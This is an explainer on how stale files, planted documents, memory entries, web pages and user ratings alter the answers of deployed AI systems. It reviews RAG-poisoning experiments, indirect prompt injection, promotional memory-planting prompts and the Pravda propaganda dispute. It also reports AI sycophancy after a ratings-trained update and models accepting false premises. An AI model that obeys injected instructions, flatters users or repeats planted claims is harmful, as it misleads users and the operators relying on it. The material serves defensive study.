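# Unapproved data and false user feedback in deployed AI systems

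## What a released AI system still takes in, and who approves it

Unapproved data and false user feedback can change how an AI system behaves after its developer has released it. Most of the systems covered here run on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot. A language model produces text by calculating which words are likely to come next, given all the text it has received so far. It calculates this using billions of numbers called weights, which the developer sets during training.

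After release, a model's weights normally stay the same. Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* that production assistants overwhelmingly keep the weights frozen for the individual user and rely on stored text instead. The model's answer also depends on its input. Besides the user's question, the company running the model includes standing instructions, passages from company documents, notes from earlier conversations and web search results. If any of these change, the same weights can produce a different answer. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) treats this as a method for adapting a frozen model through instructions, examples and evidence that accompany each query.

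A *deployed system* is a model in use, together with its instructions, search index, memory, tools and update process. *Ingestion* is the step at which outside data enters that system, whether for one answer or for lasting use.

In an invented example, an online shop gave customers 60 days to return a purchase until the end of last year, and now gives them 30. The shop has an AI assistant that answers customers and helps staff, and a file containing the old policy is still on a shared drive. The file is genuine and unaltered, but out of date. How much damage it does depends on where in the system it ends up.

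### The four places where new data lands

A file's effect is shortest when the file enters only the input for one answer. An employee attaches the old policy to a chat and asks for a reply to a customer, and the assistant writes that the customer has 60 days. A colleague who doesn't attach the policy doesn't get that reply, because the system itself hasn't changed. ChatGPT's temporary chats work almost this way. OpenAI says its temporary chats create no memories and aren't used to improve its models, unless the user later saves them as regular chats.

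Anything the system looks up live goes to the same place. Microsoft's *Connectors overview* describes "federated" connectors, then in early preview, which fetch data live from another service and store no copy in the index. But as long as the old policy stays on the server, each new lookup may bring it back.

Within one long conversation, by contrast, the effect may fade. When a conversation outgrows the model's input limit, coding assistants replace it with a summary, which is called compaction. Dennis and colleagues simulated this with ten software-development conversations and a small open model, which they asked 1,146 questions about the original material. The model answered 90.1% correctly with the full conversation in its input, 43.2% after one summary and about 60,000 tokens (word fragments) of new work, and 36.8% after three such rounds. An AI model wrote the conversations, and a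 larger model might retain more. Still, a shop could not be sure whether a stray line about 60 days would survive a long session.

A search index keeps the file for longer. The index stores searchable passages for *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which the system finds passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. With Microsoft's "synced" connectors, an administrator links an outside source such as Google Drive or Salesforce once, and the software copies its contents into the organisation's index and keeps checking for changes. Employees see only items they are allowed to open at the source, although Microsoft also offers a setting that shows results from a source to everyone in the organisation. If the old policy is in a connected folder, any employee with access who asks about refunds may get the answer "60 days", even though they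 did nothing to add the file.

Deleting the file may not immediately stop the assistant from using it. An incremental crawl, the quicker kind of index update, processes only items that are new or changed since the last crawl. Microsoft warns that items deleted at the source stay in the index until a full crawl removes them. Administrators can choose how often crawls run, and the slowest option in Microsoft's setup guide is every fourth week. On that schedule, the shop's assistant could keep quoting the policy for most of a month after the shop deleted it.

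*Agent memory* is information that a system saves from one session and retrieves in later ones. It is usually ordinary text, which the software puts back into the model's input when it seems relevant, so the weights again stay the same. If the assistant saves a note from the employee's chat that the shop accepts returns for 60 days, the employee can get the wrong reply in later chats without attaching the file. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, users can ask ChatGPT to save a detail, but it can also save details that it rates as useful. Deleting the chat does not delete the memory, so to remove the information, the user has to delete both and clear it from any files and connected apps that contain it.

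Most memories affect one user, but some systems share them. GitHub, which hosts software projects in shared stores called repositories, gives its Copilot assistant both kinds. A user's preferences apply only to that user, while facts about a repository are available to everyone who uses the memory feature there. Only the activity of people with permission to change the code can create a shared fact. Copilot also checks each fact against the current code before using it, and deletes entries that go unused for 28 days. These limits are sensible, but successful use can restart the 28-day clock, so an entry in regular use may last indefinitely. The check can also miss errors when the code itself is out of date. If a forgotten file in the shop's website still contained the number 60, a wrong fact about refunds could pass. According to the documentation for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, asking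 the agent to forget such a memory only downvotes it, and permanent deletion has to be done in GitHub's settings.

The last place is the training data for the next *checkpoint*, a saved version of a model's weights that the operator can deploy or restore. Training on this data changes the weights themselves. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that conversations from personal accounts may be used for training unless the user opts out, while business accounts are excluded by default. If a personal user who has opted out clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a response, the entire conversation may still be used for training.

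Ratings matter because of *preference tuning*, which trains a model to give highly rated responses more often and poorly rated ones less often. The model writes responses to a prompt, a rating process scores them, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to favour the better-scoring ones. The ratings may reflect correctness, safety or simply whether users liked the answer. Suppose a public chatbot tells some shoppers they have 60 days to return an item and tells others they have 30. The first group will probably click thumbs-up more often, in good faith, because they got better news. One click would have little effect, but if the developer trains on thousands of them, the next checkpoint could be more likely to promise generous terms, including to customers of other shops. The developer couldn't undo this by deleting a file, because the change would be in the model's weights.

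Something similar happened by accident in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made ChatGPT markedly more flattering. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update had added users' thumbs ratings as a training signal, and that this, combined with other changes, probably amplified the shift. User feedback can also change a model quickly. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the coding company Cursor turns users' reactions into training signals and ships a new checkpoint as often as every five hours.

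| Where the data lands | How long the effect lasts | Whom it reaches | What the old refund policy does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input for one answer | That answer or conversation, and again whenever the system fetches the same source | Usually one user | One customer gets a wrong reply |
| Search index | Until an update removes or replaces the entry | Usually one organisation, within its access permissions | Any employee who asks may get the wrong period |
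| Agent memory | Until someone deletes the entry or it expires | One user, or a whole team if the memory is shared | The error returns in new chats without the file |
| Training data for the next checkpoint | Until the operator replaces the checkpoint or restores an earlier one | All users of that checkpoint | The model leans towards generous refund terms |

The table shows the usual pattern, but there are exceptions. A public chatbot's index can reach all of its users, and training can reach just one user. In the same experiment, Dennis and colleagues also trained a small add-on to the weights for each set of conversations, and the model then answered 80.4% of the questions with no conversation in its input. In that test, material in the weights lasted far better than material in summaries.

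### Approval, shadow data and shadow AI

Data or feedback is *unauthorised* when nobody responsible for the system decided to let it influence the system in that way, whether or not its content is true. The old 60-day policy is unauthorised because the shop's managers once approved it as a promise to customers, but never as a source for this year's answers.

Approvals differ greatly in how much they cover. Under OpenAI's *Company knowledge in ChatGPT*, the workspace must allow each source and the user must have access to it, but neither step involves reviewing the documents inside. Similarly, when an administrator links a shared drive, the approval automatically extends to every file that anyone later saves there. Approval is narrower for GitHub's memory, where the permission prompt covers saving a single memory. Since a change that GitHub (2026) announced in May, that prompt states whether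 the entry will be private or visible to all contributors. Cursor decides after training, when it runs automated tests on the finished checkpoint before deploying it. Those tests can detect a worse model, but they don't check the individual user reactions used to train it.

*Shadow data* is data that a system uses although no responsible person approved or recorded it as a source. Proctor's *What Is Shadow Data in Agentic AI?* describes it as the working files, outdated extracts and copies kept for convenience that sit inside fully approved systems and are often easier to use than the official records. In one of his cases, a mining company found that its maintenance-planning agent was reading a spreadsheet that an engineer had kept privately for ten years. The spreadsheet contained judgements that the official system lacked, so the company moved its logic into that system, made the engineer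 the responsible owner and then cut off the agent's access to the file. The case shows that shadow data can be better than the approved data, but Proctor gives no figures on how common the problem is, and he works for a consultancy that sells audits for shadow data.

In computer security, "shadow data" has an older meaning, which is data that an organisation ought to keep track of but does not. An IBM manager gave IT Brew (2024) the example of uploads to unapproved cloud services. The worry is confidentiality. IBM's *Hidden risk of shadow data and shadow AI* reports that such data played a part in 35% of the breaches in a study of 604 organisations. IronCore Labs' *AI Shadow Data White Paper v2.0 Download* applies this meaning to AI because a search index holds further copies of sensitive documents. The refund policy shows how the two meanings differ. It isn't confidential, since the shop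 published it, but it can still spoil the assistant's answers. IBM's percentage therefore doesn't measure how often AI systems answer from unapproved files.

*What is shadow AI?* (Krantz, Jonker and McGrath, 2024) defines *shadow AI* as the use of AI tools by employees or other end users without the IT department's approval or oversight. An employee who drafts refund replies in a private chatbot account is using shadow AI, even if they work from the current policy. If the shop's official assistant answers from the old policy, that is shadow data in an approved tool.

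The equivalent term for ratings is *unauthorised feedback*, which means ratings or user behaviour that influence a model in a way its operator did not approve, whether deliberately or by accident. Even sincere ratings can count as unauthorised feedback. For example, OpenAI chose to train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in April 2025 but did not approve the flattery that followed.

### Accident, commercial manipulation and attack

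The forgotten refund policy is an accident, as was the GPT-4o update. Nobody wanted either result, so nobody will try to cause it again after the operator fixes it.

In commercial manipulation, a business tries to bias a system in its own favour. Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts with which 31 companies tried to plant promotional entries in the memory of AI assistants. Most were embedded in buttons offering to summarise a page with AI. Clicking the button opened the user's own assistant with a prefilled prompt that asked for the summary and also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The memory entry counts as unauthorised because the user had agreed only to the summary. Microsoft counted attempts, whether or not they succeeded. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several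 cases Microsoft's researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported earlier.

Attackers aim to steal, defraud or sabotage. A fraudster who wants a refund on a two-month-old purchase might slip a false policy into a folder that the shop indexes. The false policy is a *poisoned item*, meaning a document, memory entry or feedback record that someone plants to change a system's behaviour.

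A planted document can contain commands as well as false facts. *Indirect prompt injection* is text in a document, web page or tool result that a model follows as an instruction although its user did not write it. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) introduced the term. *Generative AI Models* (2024), a report from Germany's federal cybersecurity office, says it differs from ordinary prompt injection because the manipulation comes through unchecked third-party sources, such as websites or emails, and not from the user. It works because many applications combine the developer's instructions and outside text into one text, without a reliable way to mark which parts are commands. In the shop's case, a customer's email might contain a hidden line telling any AI that processes it to approve the refund. The assistant may pay the refund if it treats that line as an instruction instead of as part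 of the email.

The technique does not show why someone used it. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, confirmed about 15,300 such instructions in web pages and server responses. Roughly 1,500 were meant to improve somebody's reputation, 4,000 to protect a site's content from AI systems, and 3,000 to expose automated visitors. Site operators themselves had placed four in five of the instructions in the data from a broad public web archive. But the motive affects what an operator should expect next. A stale file stays as it is until someone removes it, whereas a fraudster whose false policy disappears from the index can write another.

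## Unapproved documents in an organisation's search index

A file in a search index can affect an answer only if the search retrieves it for someone's question. In the standard design, the search selects passages by how closely they resemble the question, regardless of whether they are approved, so it sometimes ranks a forgotten draft above the official policy.

### From a shared folder to the model's input

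Suppose that last year an employee of the online shop drafted an FAQ page for the website that promised customers 60 days to return a purchase. The managers never approved the page, but it is still on the shared drive, in the same folder as the current policy, which allows 30 days.

When an administrator connects the drive, the software copies both files and splits each into passages, often called chunks, because search works better on short texts and the model's input has limited room. Passage sizes vary a good deal. *Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) searched passages of about 100 words, while *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) used passages of 128 to 512 characters. Splitting can separate a statement from the words that qualify it. If "draft, not approved" appears only at the top of the employee's page, the passage that promises 60 days may enter the index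 without that label.

Next, a program called an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) used one embedding model that produces 384 numbers per text and another that produces 1,536. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The index stores each passage with its vector. When a customer asks a question, the software turns the question into a vector and compares that vector with the stored ones.

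A common measure for the comparison is cosine similarity. For a question vector q and a passage vector d, it is

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

The upper part, q · d, is the dot product. The software multiplies each number in q by the number in the same position in d, then adds up the results. The lower part is the product of the two vectors' lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Dividing by the lengths means only the vectors' directions affect the score. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a score near 0 means the texts have little in common.

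An invented example with three numbers per vector shows how the draft can rank first. A customer asks "How long do I have to return something?", and the embedding model turns the question into (2, 1, 2), a vector of length 3.

| Passage | Vector | Length | Dot product with the question | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unapproved draft: "How long do I have to return something? You have 60 days." | (2, 2, 1) | 3 | 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 | 8 / (3 × 3) = 0.89 |
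| Official policy: "The statutory and contractual return period ends 30 days after delivery." | (2, 6, 3) | 7 | 4 + 6 + 6 = 16 | 16 / (3 × 7) = 0.76 |
| Gift card terms | (6, −2, −3) | 7 | 12 − 2 − 6 = 4 | 4 / (3 × 7) = 0.19 |

The draft ranks first in the search results because its author wrote it the way customers talk, whereas a lawyer wrote the policy. The ranking formula has no term for approval, authorship or date.

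Finally, the software passes the k highest-ranking passages to the model. The operator sets k, often to 5 or 10. If k is 1, the model receives only the draft and will probably answer "60 days". If k is 2, it receives both passages and has to choose between 60 and 30 days. Unless the operator includes each document's status in the input, the model can judge the passages only by their wording.

Some systems rank by the dot product alone, without dividing by the vectors' lengths. In the example this would reverse the order, with 16 for the policy and 8 for the draft, but only by luck. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found the dot product easier to exploit than cosine similarity, probably because an attacker can raise the score by lengthening a passage's vector as well as by turning it towards the question.

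Many systems also add a reranker between the search and the model. This second model reads the question together with each candidate passage and reorders the candidates. According to Nie and colleagues, rerankers rank passages higher when they make sense on their own and answer the question directly. The employee's draft does both, so a reranker might well leave it in first place.

### How documents get in without an attacker

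A connector to a shared drive that nobody has tidied lets the most unapproved documents into the index. Access permissions limit who can retrieve a file, but they are often looser than anyone intended. Microsoft attributes most oversharing inside organisations to configuration rather than malice, such as sites open to the whole company, sharing options that default to "everyone", and folders whose permissions don't match those of the site around them. Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* adds that Copilot, its AI assistant, gives nobody new access but makes existing access far more visible. A file that no one would have found by browsing can now turn up in an answer. Microsoft is mainly concerned with confidential data such as personnel files, but the same settings would also show the draft returns page to every employee who asks about refunds.

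Stale copies are harder to deal with because search barely distinguishes them from the current version. If the shop's old and new policies differ only in the number of days, their vectors will usually be almost the same, and either could rank first. The person who updates the policy may not know that a colleague saved a copy in another folder two years ago.

Employees can edit a wiki page after somebody has approved it, and the next index update then brings in the new wording under the old approval. Support tickets, which record customers' requests and the staff's replies, can mislead even when they are accurate. For example, a ticket may correctly record that an employee once made an exception and let a regular customer return a coat after 50 days. An assistant that retrieves the ticket to answer a general question about returns may treat it as evidence of the rule.

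The figures found on how common such files are come from Concentric AI, which sells data-security software and so has an interest in the result. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot has access to three million sensitive data records per organization*, the organisations in the company's survey held an average of 10 million duplicate records and nearly 7 million records more than ten years old. Petri's *Copilot Didn't Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* cites the company's 2025 estimate that 16% of business-critical data in the average Microsoft 365 customer's account is overshared. None of these figures measures how many unapproved documents are in an AI system's index or how many answers rely on them. A ten-year-old record may still be correct, a duplicate may be a copy of an approved document, and an overshared file may be accurate.

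There is better evidence on what happens once a wrong document is in the index. For each of 921 factual questions, Korn added one passage to a collection of about 2.68 million Wikipedia passages. The added passage stated a wrong answer in ordinary encyclopaedic prose, with no wording designed to make it rank higher in the search. He did this partly to represent outdated files and conflicting policy versions. The search returned the wrong passage in its top ten results for about 61.5% of the questions. When it did, and the model (GPT-5-mini) had answered correctly without the passage, the model switched to the wrong answer in 49.3% of cases. Across all 921 questions, the rate was 32.8%.

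That is a lot for one careless document among millions. However, an AI model was given the question when it wrote each passage, so the passages probably matched the questions more closely than most old files would. A superseded policy, though, may match a question as closely as the current one does. The experiment also tested general knowledge, some of which GPT-5-mini had presumably learned in training. It could not have learned a particular shop's return period in training, so it would have less basis for rejecting a wrong document.

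### PoisonedRAG and its two conditions

An attacker can choose a question that users are likely to ask and plant texts in the collection a RAG system retrieves from, to make the system give a chosen false answer. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) presents what it describes as the first such attack.

Zou and colleagues derived two conditions that a planted text has to meet. The retrieval condition is that the text's vector must be similar enough to the question's vector for the text to reach the top k. The generation condition is that the text, once in the input, must lead the model to give the false answer. The two can conflict, because a text that merely repeats the question is easy to retrieve but contains no answer. The researchers therefore combined a copy of the question, which secured retrieval, with a short passage that stated the false answer as fact. GPT-4 wrote these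 passages and needed fewer than three attempts on average to produce one that worked.

The main tests covered 100 questions for each of three collections, which held between 2.7 million and 8.8 million texts. The researchers planted five texts per question, and the system passed five texts to the model. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the false answer appeared for 97% of the questions on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries answered from Wikipedia. The rates were 99% and 91% on the other two collections. The attacker needed no access to the search software or the model. A second version of the attack, which used the internals of the embedding model to refine the texts, also had a rate of 97% on Natural Questions.

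Comparison attacks confirmed that both conditions matter. Texts that only repeated the question filled the search results but succeeded 3% of the time. Texts designed to sway the model but not to attract the search succeeded 2% of the time. Planting only the false passages, without the copied question, still succeeded 69% of the time on Natural Questions and every time on one of the other collections, which is more troubling for organisations without any attackers. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, later removed the copied question from PoisonedRAG's own texts, and the search still returned 93% of them, because a false statement on the right subject is often similar enough to the question to be retrieved.

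The attacker had an advantage in this experiment because there were five planted texts and the input had room for only five. The false texts could displace every correct one, and they nearly always did. The model then had no conflicting evidence to weigh, and an employee who read five documents that all gave 60 days would also believe them.

### Fewer planted texts and more correct ones

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) later introduced CorruptRAG, which limits the attacker to one planted text per question. Because correct passages now appear beside it, the planted text presents the correct answer as outdated and the false one as a recent update. This suits an organisation's documents well, because real policies replace one another and a genuine notice of change reads much the same.

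Zhang and colleagues tested 13 attacks under common conditions, with GPT-4o-mini as the model. PoisonedRAG succeeded on 62% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 97% in the original study. They think the difference comes mainly from the change of model, which was necessary because Google had withdrawn PaLM 2. They then added more passages containing the correct answers, in two stages. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell to 11% and then to 3%, while the rate for CorruptRAG's more fluent version fell from 88% to 50% and then to 20%.

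A planted text can succeed even in a large index. PoisonedRAG reached a 91% attack success rate in a collection of 8.8 million texts, because almost all of those texts were about something else and never competed for a place in the top five results. In the original Natural Questions collection, most questions brought up only one correct text. The expanded versions protected the system because they contained more correct passages on the same point. An organisation's own rules may be poorly protected, since the shop might state its return period in only one official document. Repeating the rule in twenty places would dilute a planted text, but the shop would then have to find all the outdated copies the next time the rule changed.

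### Newer models and fuller systems

The problem persists in newer models. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) planted one text of at most 100 words per question and tested eight models on three question sets. They kept only questions that the system answered correctly without the planted text. The table gives the lowest and highest attack success rates across the three sets for five of the models. The planted text either asserts the false answer, as in PoisonedRAG, or presents it as an update, as in CorruptRAG.

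| Model | Plain false statement | False "update" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 61–73% | 70–85% |
| GPT-4o | 25–44% | 36–57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40–66% | 80–91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30–46% | 69–91% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 35–49% | 46–60% |

GPT-5.5 resisted plain false statements about as well as the older GPT-4o did, but false updates worked on it far more often. This may be because developers want models to prefer recent documents to what they learned in training, which is the point of RAG, and a false update exploits that preference. GPT-5.5 is the newest model tested in these experiments, so the results don't show how the models of late 2026 behave.

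These rates are also probably somewhat too high, because Zhurekbay and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the false answer appeared anywhere in the response. A model that wrote "one document says 60 days, but the policy says 30" would count as fooled. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, criticise such measures for counting a mention of the planted answer as an endorsement of it, and found that the choice of criterion can change which defence looks best. This way of counting may inflate the rates most for models that explain their reasoning at length.

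Korn avoided the problem by having a model judge whether each response adopted the false answer. He also compared whole systems, all running on GPT-5-mini, with one CorruptRAG text planted per question. Among questions that each system had previously answered correctly, the attack succeeded 81.9% of the time on plain RAG, so loose counting does not fully explain the high rates. It succeeded 43.8% of the time on agentic RAG, in which the model decides what to search for and can search again. The lowest rate was 24.4%, for a recursive language model, which writes small programs to look through all the passages of every relevant article, typically about 2,600 passages. Korn could not tell whether the lower rate was due to the method or to the far larger amount of correct text. A fourth design, in which several copies of the model debate the documents, had a rate of 45.5% but failed to give a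 definite answer to 41.4% of the questions even when nothing was planted.

The worst part for someone relying on the answer may be that these systems rarely mention when documents contradict each other. Korn's judge found that plain RAG gave the correct answer and pointed out the contradiction in 7.5% of responses under attack. Human checks suggested that this figure was about twice too high, so the true share is probably below 5%. An employee at the shop who got the wrong period would rarely learn that another document gave a different one.

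Splitting and reranking can stop an attack that was not designed for them. In most experiments, the planted text enters the index in one piece. Nie and colleagues and *Confundo* (2026) both criticise earlier attacks for working when documents are too short to need splitting. When Nie and colleagues put PoisonedRAG's texts through the full process, its success with GPT-4o on Natural Questions fell from 88% to 13%. They also designed texts whose parts each made sense alone and suited a reranker, and success rose to 92%. To design these texts, they used openly available models of the same type as those in the target system, but not the target's own models.

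The drop to 13% may also overstate the protection an ordinary company gets. A 100-word passage like Korn's is roughly 600 characters, which is more than the largest size Nie and colleagues tried. A system with longer passages would leave many short planted texts whole.

Thornton's experiments show how much the attacker's knowledge of the target can matter. He tested planted texts in a collection of 156,777 documents from a large network-security company. The search never returned texts he had written for a different collection, but it ranked texts he adapted with the company's own embedding model first or second every time. He tried only three scenarios there, and he measured retrieval, not the final answers. Elsewhere in the study, adding keyword search to vector search cut the success rate of one type of attack from 38% to zero in 50 attempts, but 20–44% succeeded when the attacker targeted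 both kinds of search.

### Who can write to the index

In all these experiments, the researchers put the planted texts into the collection themselves. An 82% success rate is therefore the chance of a wrong answer once a text has been planted and someone asks a question that the attacker foresaw, and doesn't measure how likely a company is to suffer such an attack. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, but Wikipedia is public, so the estimate is of little use for judging the risk to a company's shared drive.

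Predicting the question is also harder in practice than in the tests. Before searching, a chat system often rewrites the user's latest message to take account of the earlier conversation. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks worked less well in such conversations because the planted texts matched the original wording. But a shop's customers ask about returns in fairly predictable ways, and a fraudster can ask the assistant the question directly, in words that match the planted text.

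Any employee who can save a file to an indexed folder can plant a document without special skill. The file's permissions determine who it can reach, so if files are shared with everyone by default, the false policy can reach everyone. A customer can't save files to the shared drive, but if the shop indexes its support tickets for the customer assistant, they can add text to the index by submitting a ticket.

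## Web pages and tool results read while answering

An operator that gives a chatbot web search approves the search tool but not the pages it returns. The chatbot can use any of those pages, including one that a stranger published an hour earlier. With a company's search index, somebody at least chose which folders to connect.

### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose a customer asks a public chatbot whether an online shop will still take back a coat after 45 days. The model writes one or more search queries, such as the shop's name followed by "return period", and a search service ranks web pages for each query. Software then downloads some of the top pages, removes the layout and code, and puts the remaining text, often shortened, into the model's input. The model writes its answer from that text and usually adds links to the pages.

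The wording of a question can skew the search. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) describes a test that gave each model 100 questions containing false premises. GPT-5 accepted the premise 64% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro, which was the best at spotting false premises, accepted it 20% of the time. After accepting a premise, the models looked for material that fitted it instead of checking it. A customer who asks why the shop allows 60 days may therefore get an answer based on whichever pages mention 60 days.

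AI systems may also be unable to read better pages. The American think tank FDD (2026) cites a finding by BuzzStream, a public relations firm, that 71% of major news sites block AI systems from retrieving their articles, not only from training on them. Many prominent Western outlets also charge for access, whereas state media are free to read.

The page linked below an answer may not support it. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) mentions research at Washington University in St. Louis, which found that about one in nine factual claims in the AI summaries at the top of Google's results had no support in the cited sources.

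Other tools bring in outside text in the same way, such as when an assistant checks a courier's tracking page, opens a customer's email or reads a software project. The assistant may also save this text to its memory. Approving particular pages in advance helps only until their owners change them.

### Planted pages that models repeat

A false page can mislead a model without containing any instructions, as BBC journalist Thomas Germain showed in 2026 with a post on his own blog. *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* describes how 20 minutes' work led both companies' products to tell people that Germain could eat more hot dogs than any other technology journalist. According to Futurism, Anthropic's Claude was not misled. The other chatbots sometimes noted that the claim might be a joke, but these caveats seemed to stop after Germain added a line saying the post was not satire.

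Presumably nobody else had written about the hot-dog records of technology journalists, so the search had little else to return. But a business can use the same method. Harpreet Chatha, a search consultant, told the BBC that a company can publish a list of the year's best waterproof shoes that ranks its own brand first, and that Google and ChatGPT will probably cite it.

Researchers tested this more systematically in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) by inventing a concept that had never appeared online and posting about it on sites that AI search tools often cite. Within seven days, 8 of 10 AI search platforms had cited the posts. In the most successful case, distinctive phrases from the posts appeared in 65.7% of later answers. The researchers also paid a marketing firm $14 to publish an invented research topic on five platforms. The firm finished in 28 minutes, and one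 AI search platform cited a page within the hour. However, Southern (2026) reports in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that posts on other topics mostly failed to appear in answers. An invented concept is the easiest case because there are no genuine pages about it for the search tools to cite instead.

A fabricated article can mislead an AI system even about events that have genuine news coverage. In *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026), Zhang and Stadie asked AI systems to forecast share prices, sports results, elections and economic data. For each question, a model wrote one false news report that favoured a chosen outcome and contained no instructions. When the researchers put the report directly into the input, five models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, reversed 74–82% of the forecasts that had pointed the other way. A genuine article in the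 same position changed forecasts about a third as often. Asking the models to check the evidence would not have helped much, because they labelled nearly half of the genuine news as fabricated, along with the actual fabrications.

The researchers then added the false report to a news archive and let the systems search for themselves. On political questions, a simple forecaster that searched once found the report in 33% of runs and reversed 31% of opposing forecasts. Rebuilt versions of two commercial forecasting systems, which run many searches per question, found it in 97–98% of runs and reversed 63% and 74%. In Korn's experiment with Wikipedia passages, by contrast, systems that searched more were harder to fool. Extra searches may have helped there because they could find the correct answers, whereas no search could find the outcome of a future event.

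The commercial systems would probably find a planted report less often on the live web. The archive for each period held fewer than 5,000 passages, so the false report had little competition. Some of the reversals were probably also due to chance. On stock questions, the simple forecaster reversed 33% of opposing forecasts even though it found the report in only 17% of runs. A user would struggle to notice the manipulation from results alone, because the attacker's chosen outcome sometimes came true and average accuracy barely changed.

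### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. It has very few human readers. One of its English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, concluded that the network's operators were probably trying to influence AI models and named the tactic "LLM grooming". The articles could reach a chatbot through its training data or a live search.

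NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, put 15 false claims from the network to ten chatbots. It worded each claim as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. One question was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" Ukraine's president had not banned Donald Trump's social network, which was never available in the country, but six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact. Of the 450 responses, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% refuted it and 18.22% gave no clear answer.

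Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, disputed that grooming was the cause. On 22 April 2025 they entered each of 13 prompts into ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, four times each from Manchester and Bern. Five prompts came from NewsGuard, three dealt with widely debunked claims, and five closely matched obscure Pravda stories, including some about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. Only 5% of the 416 responses supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Of the 34 responses that cited one, 14 answered NewsGuard's prompts and 20 the prompts about obscure stories. The researchers concluded that chatbots cite Pravda mainly where reputable outlets have published little, a gap known as a data void.

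The two figures, 33% and 5%, conflict less than they seem to. A third of NewsGuard's prompts imitated propagandists, and NewsGuard counted a false claim as repeated even if the chatbot added a warning, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only responses that confirmed the claim. They also ran their test nearly seven weeks after NewsGuard published its audit, by which time companies may have corrected some of the answers. (When NPR showed Microsoft some failed questions in 2026, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them.) The citation rates were similar, with about 12% of responses in NewsGuard's audit linking to a Pravda article, compared with 8% in the academic test.

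The 33% also doesn't measure the network's influence. In NewsGuard's data, about 151 responses repeated a false claim, but only 56 of the 450 responses linked to a Pravda article, so at least 95 false answers contained no such link. Some of these may have come from the two chatbots that cite no sources, and others may have relied on the Russian outlets that Pravda copies.

Other evidence also supports the data-void explanation. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reports that when NewsGuard asked chatbots about the massacre in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, which news media had covered extensively, all except DeepSeek correctly identified it as a Russian atrocity. Crovitz, NewsGuard's co-chief executive, takes a similar view in *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*. The two sides therefore largely agree on when chatbots repeat propaganda, but differ on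 how far the network's operators are responsible for it.

Alyukov and colleagues argue that a campaign aimed at data voids would concentrate on niche subjects, whereas Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material of every kind. This is reasonable evidence about the operators' intentions, but a network that publishes millions of articles will fill some voids whether or not its operators intend it to. The test also provides little evidence about training data, because a model that had learned a false claim in training could repeat it without citing any site. And reliable coverage doesn't always correct the answers. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) got misinformation from several models before and after it published articles on the claims.

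Later tests gave mixed results. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) examined which sources four chatbots cited in answers about the war in Ukraine. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 11% of responses to neutral questions and 24% of responses to questions that demanded support for a pro-Russian view, but only two links led to Pravda sites. In April 2026, Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026) found in *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem* that Claude, until then the best performer in NewsGuard's audits, repeated pro-Kremlin claims in 3 of 20 answers to typical users' questions. With only 20 answers, each one changes the rate by five percentage points.

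NPR ran the most recent test with NewsGuard in July 2026. It covered 15 false claims spread by Russia, China and Iran, each in a neutral and a leading version. Six chatbots refuted the claims about three-quarters of the time. They failed less often than ordinary search engines, which NPR counted as failing when every relevant link on the first page repeated the false claim. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both the chatbots and the search engines. Alyukov and colleagues do not appear to have repeated their test, so the academic figures are still for chatbots from spring 2025.

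| Test | When | Size | False claims | Sources cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | Published March 2025 | 10 chatbots, 450 responses | 33.55% repeated | 12% linked to Pravda articles |
| Alyukov and colleagues | April 2025 | 4 chatbots, 416 responses | 5% supported | 8% cited Pravda sites |
| Maristany de las Casas | Published October 2025 | 4 chatbots, 300 responses | Not measured | 18% cited Russian state-attributed sources |
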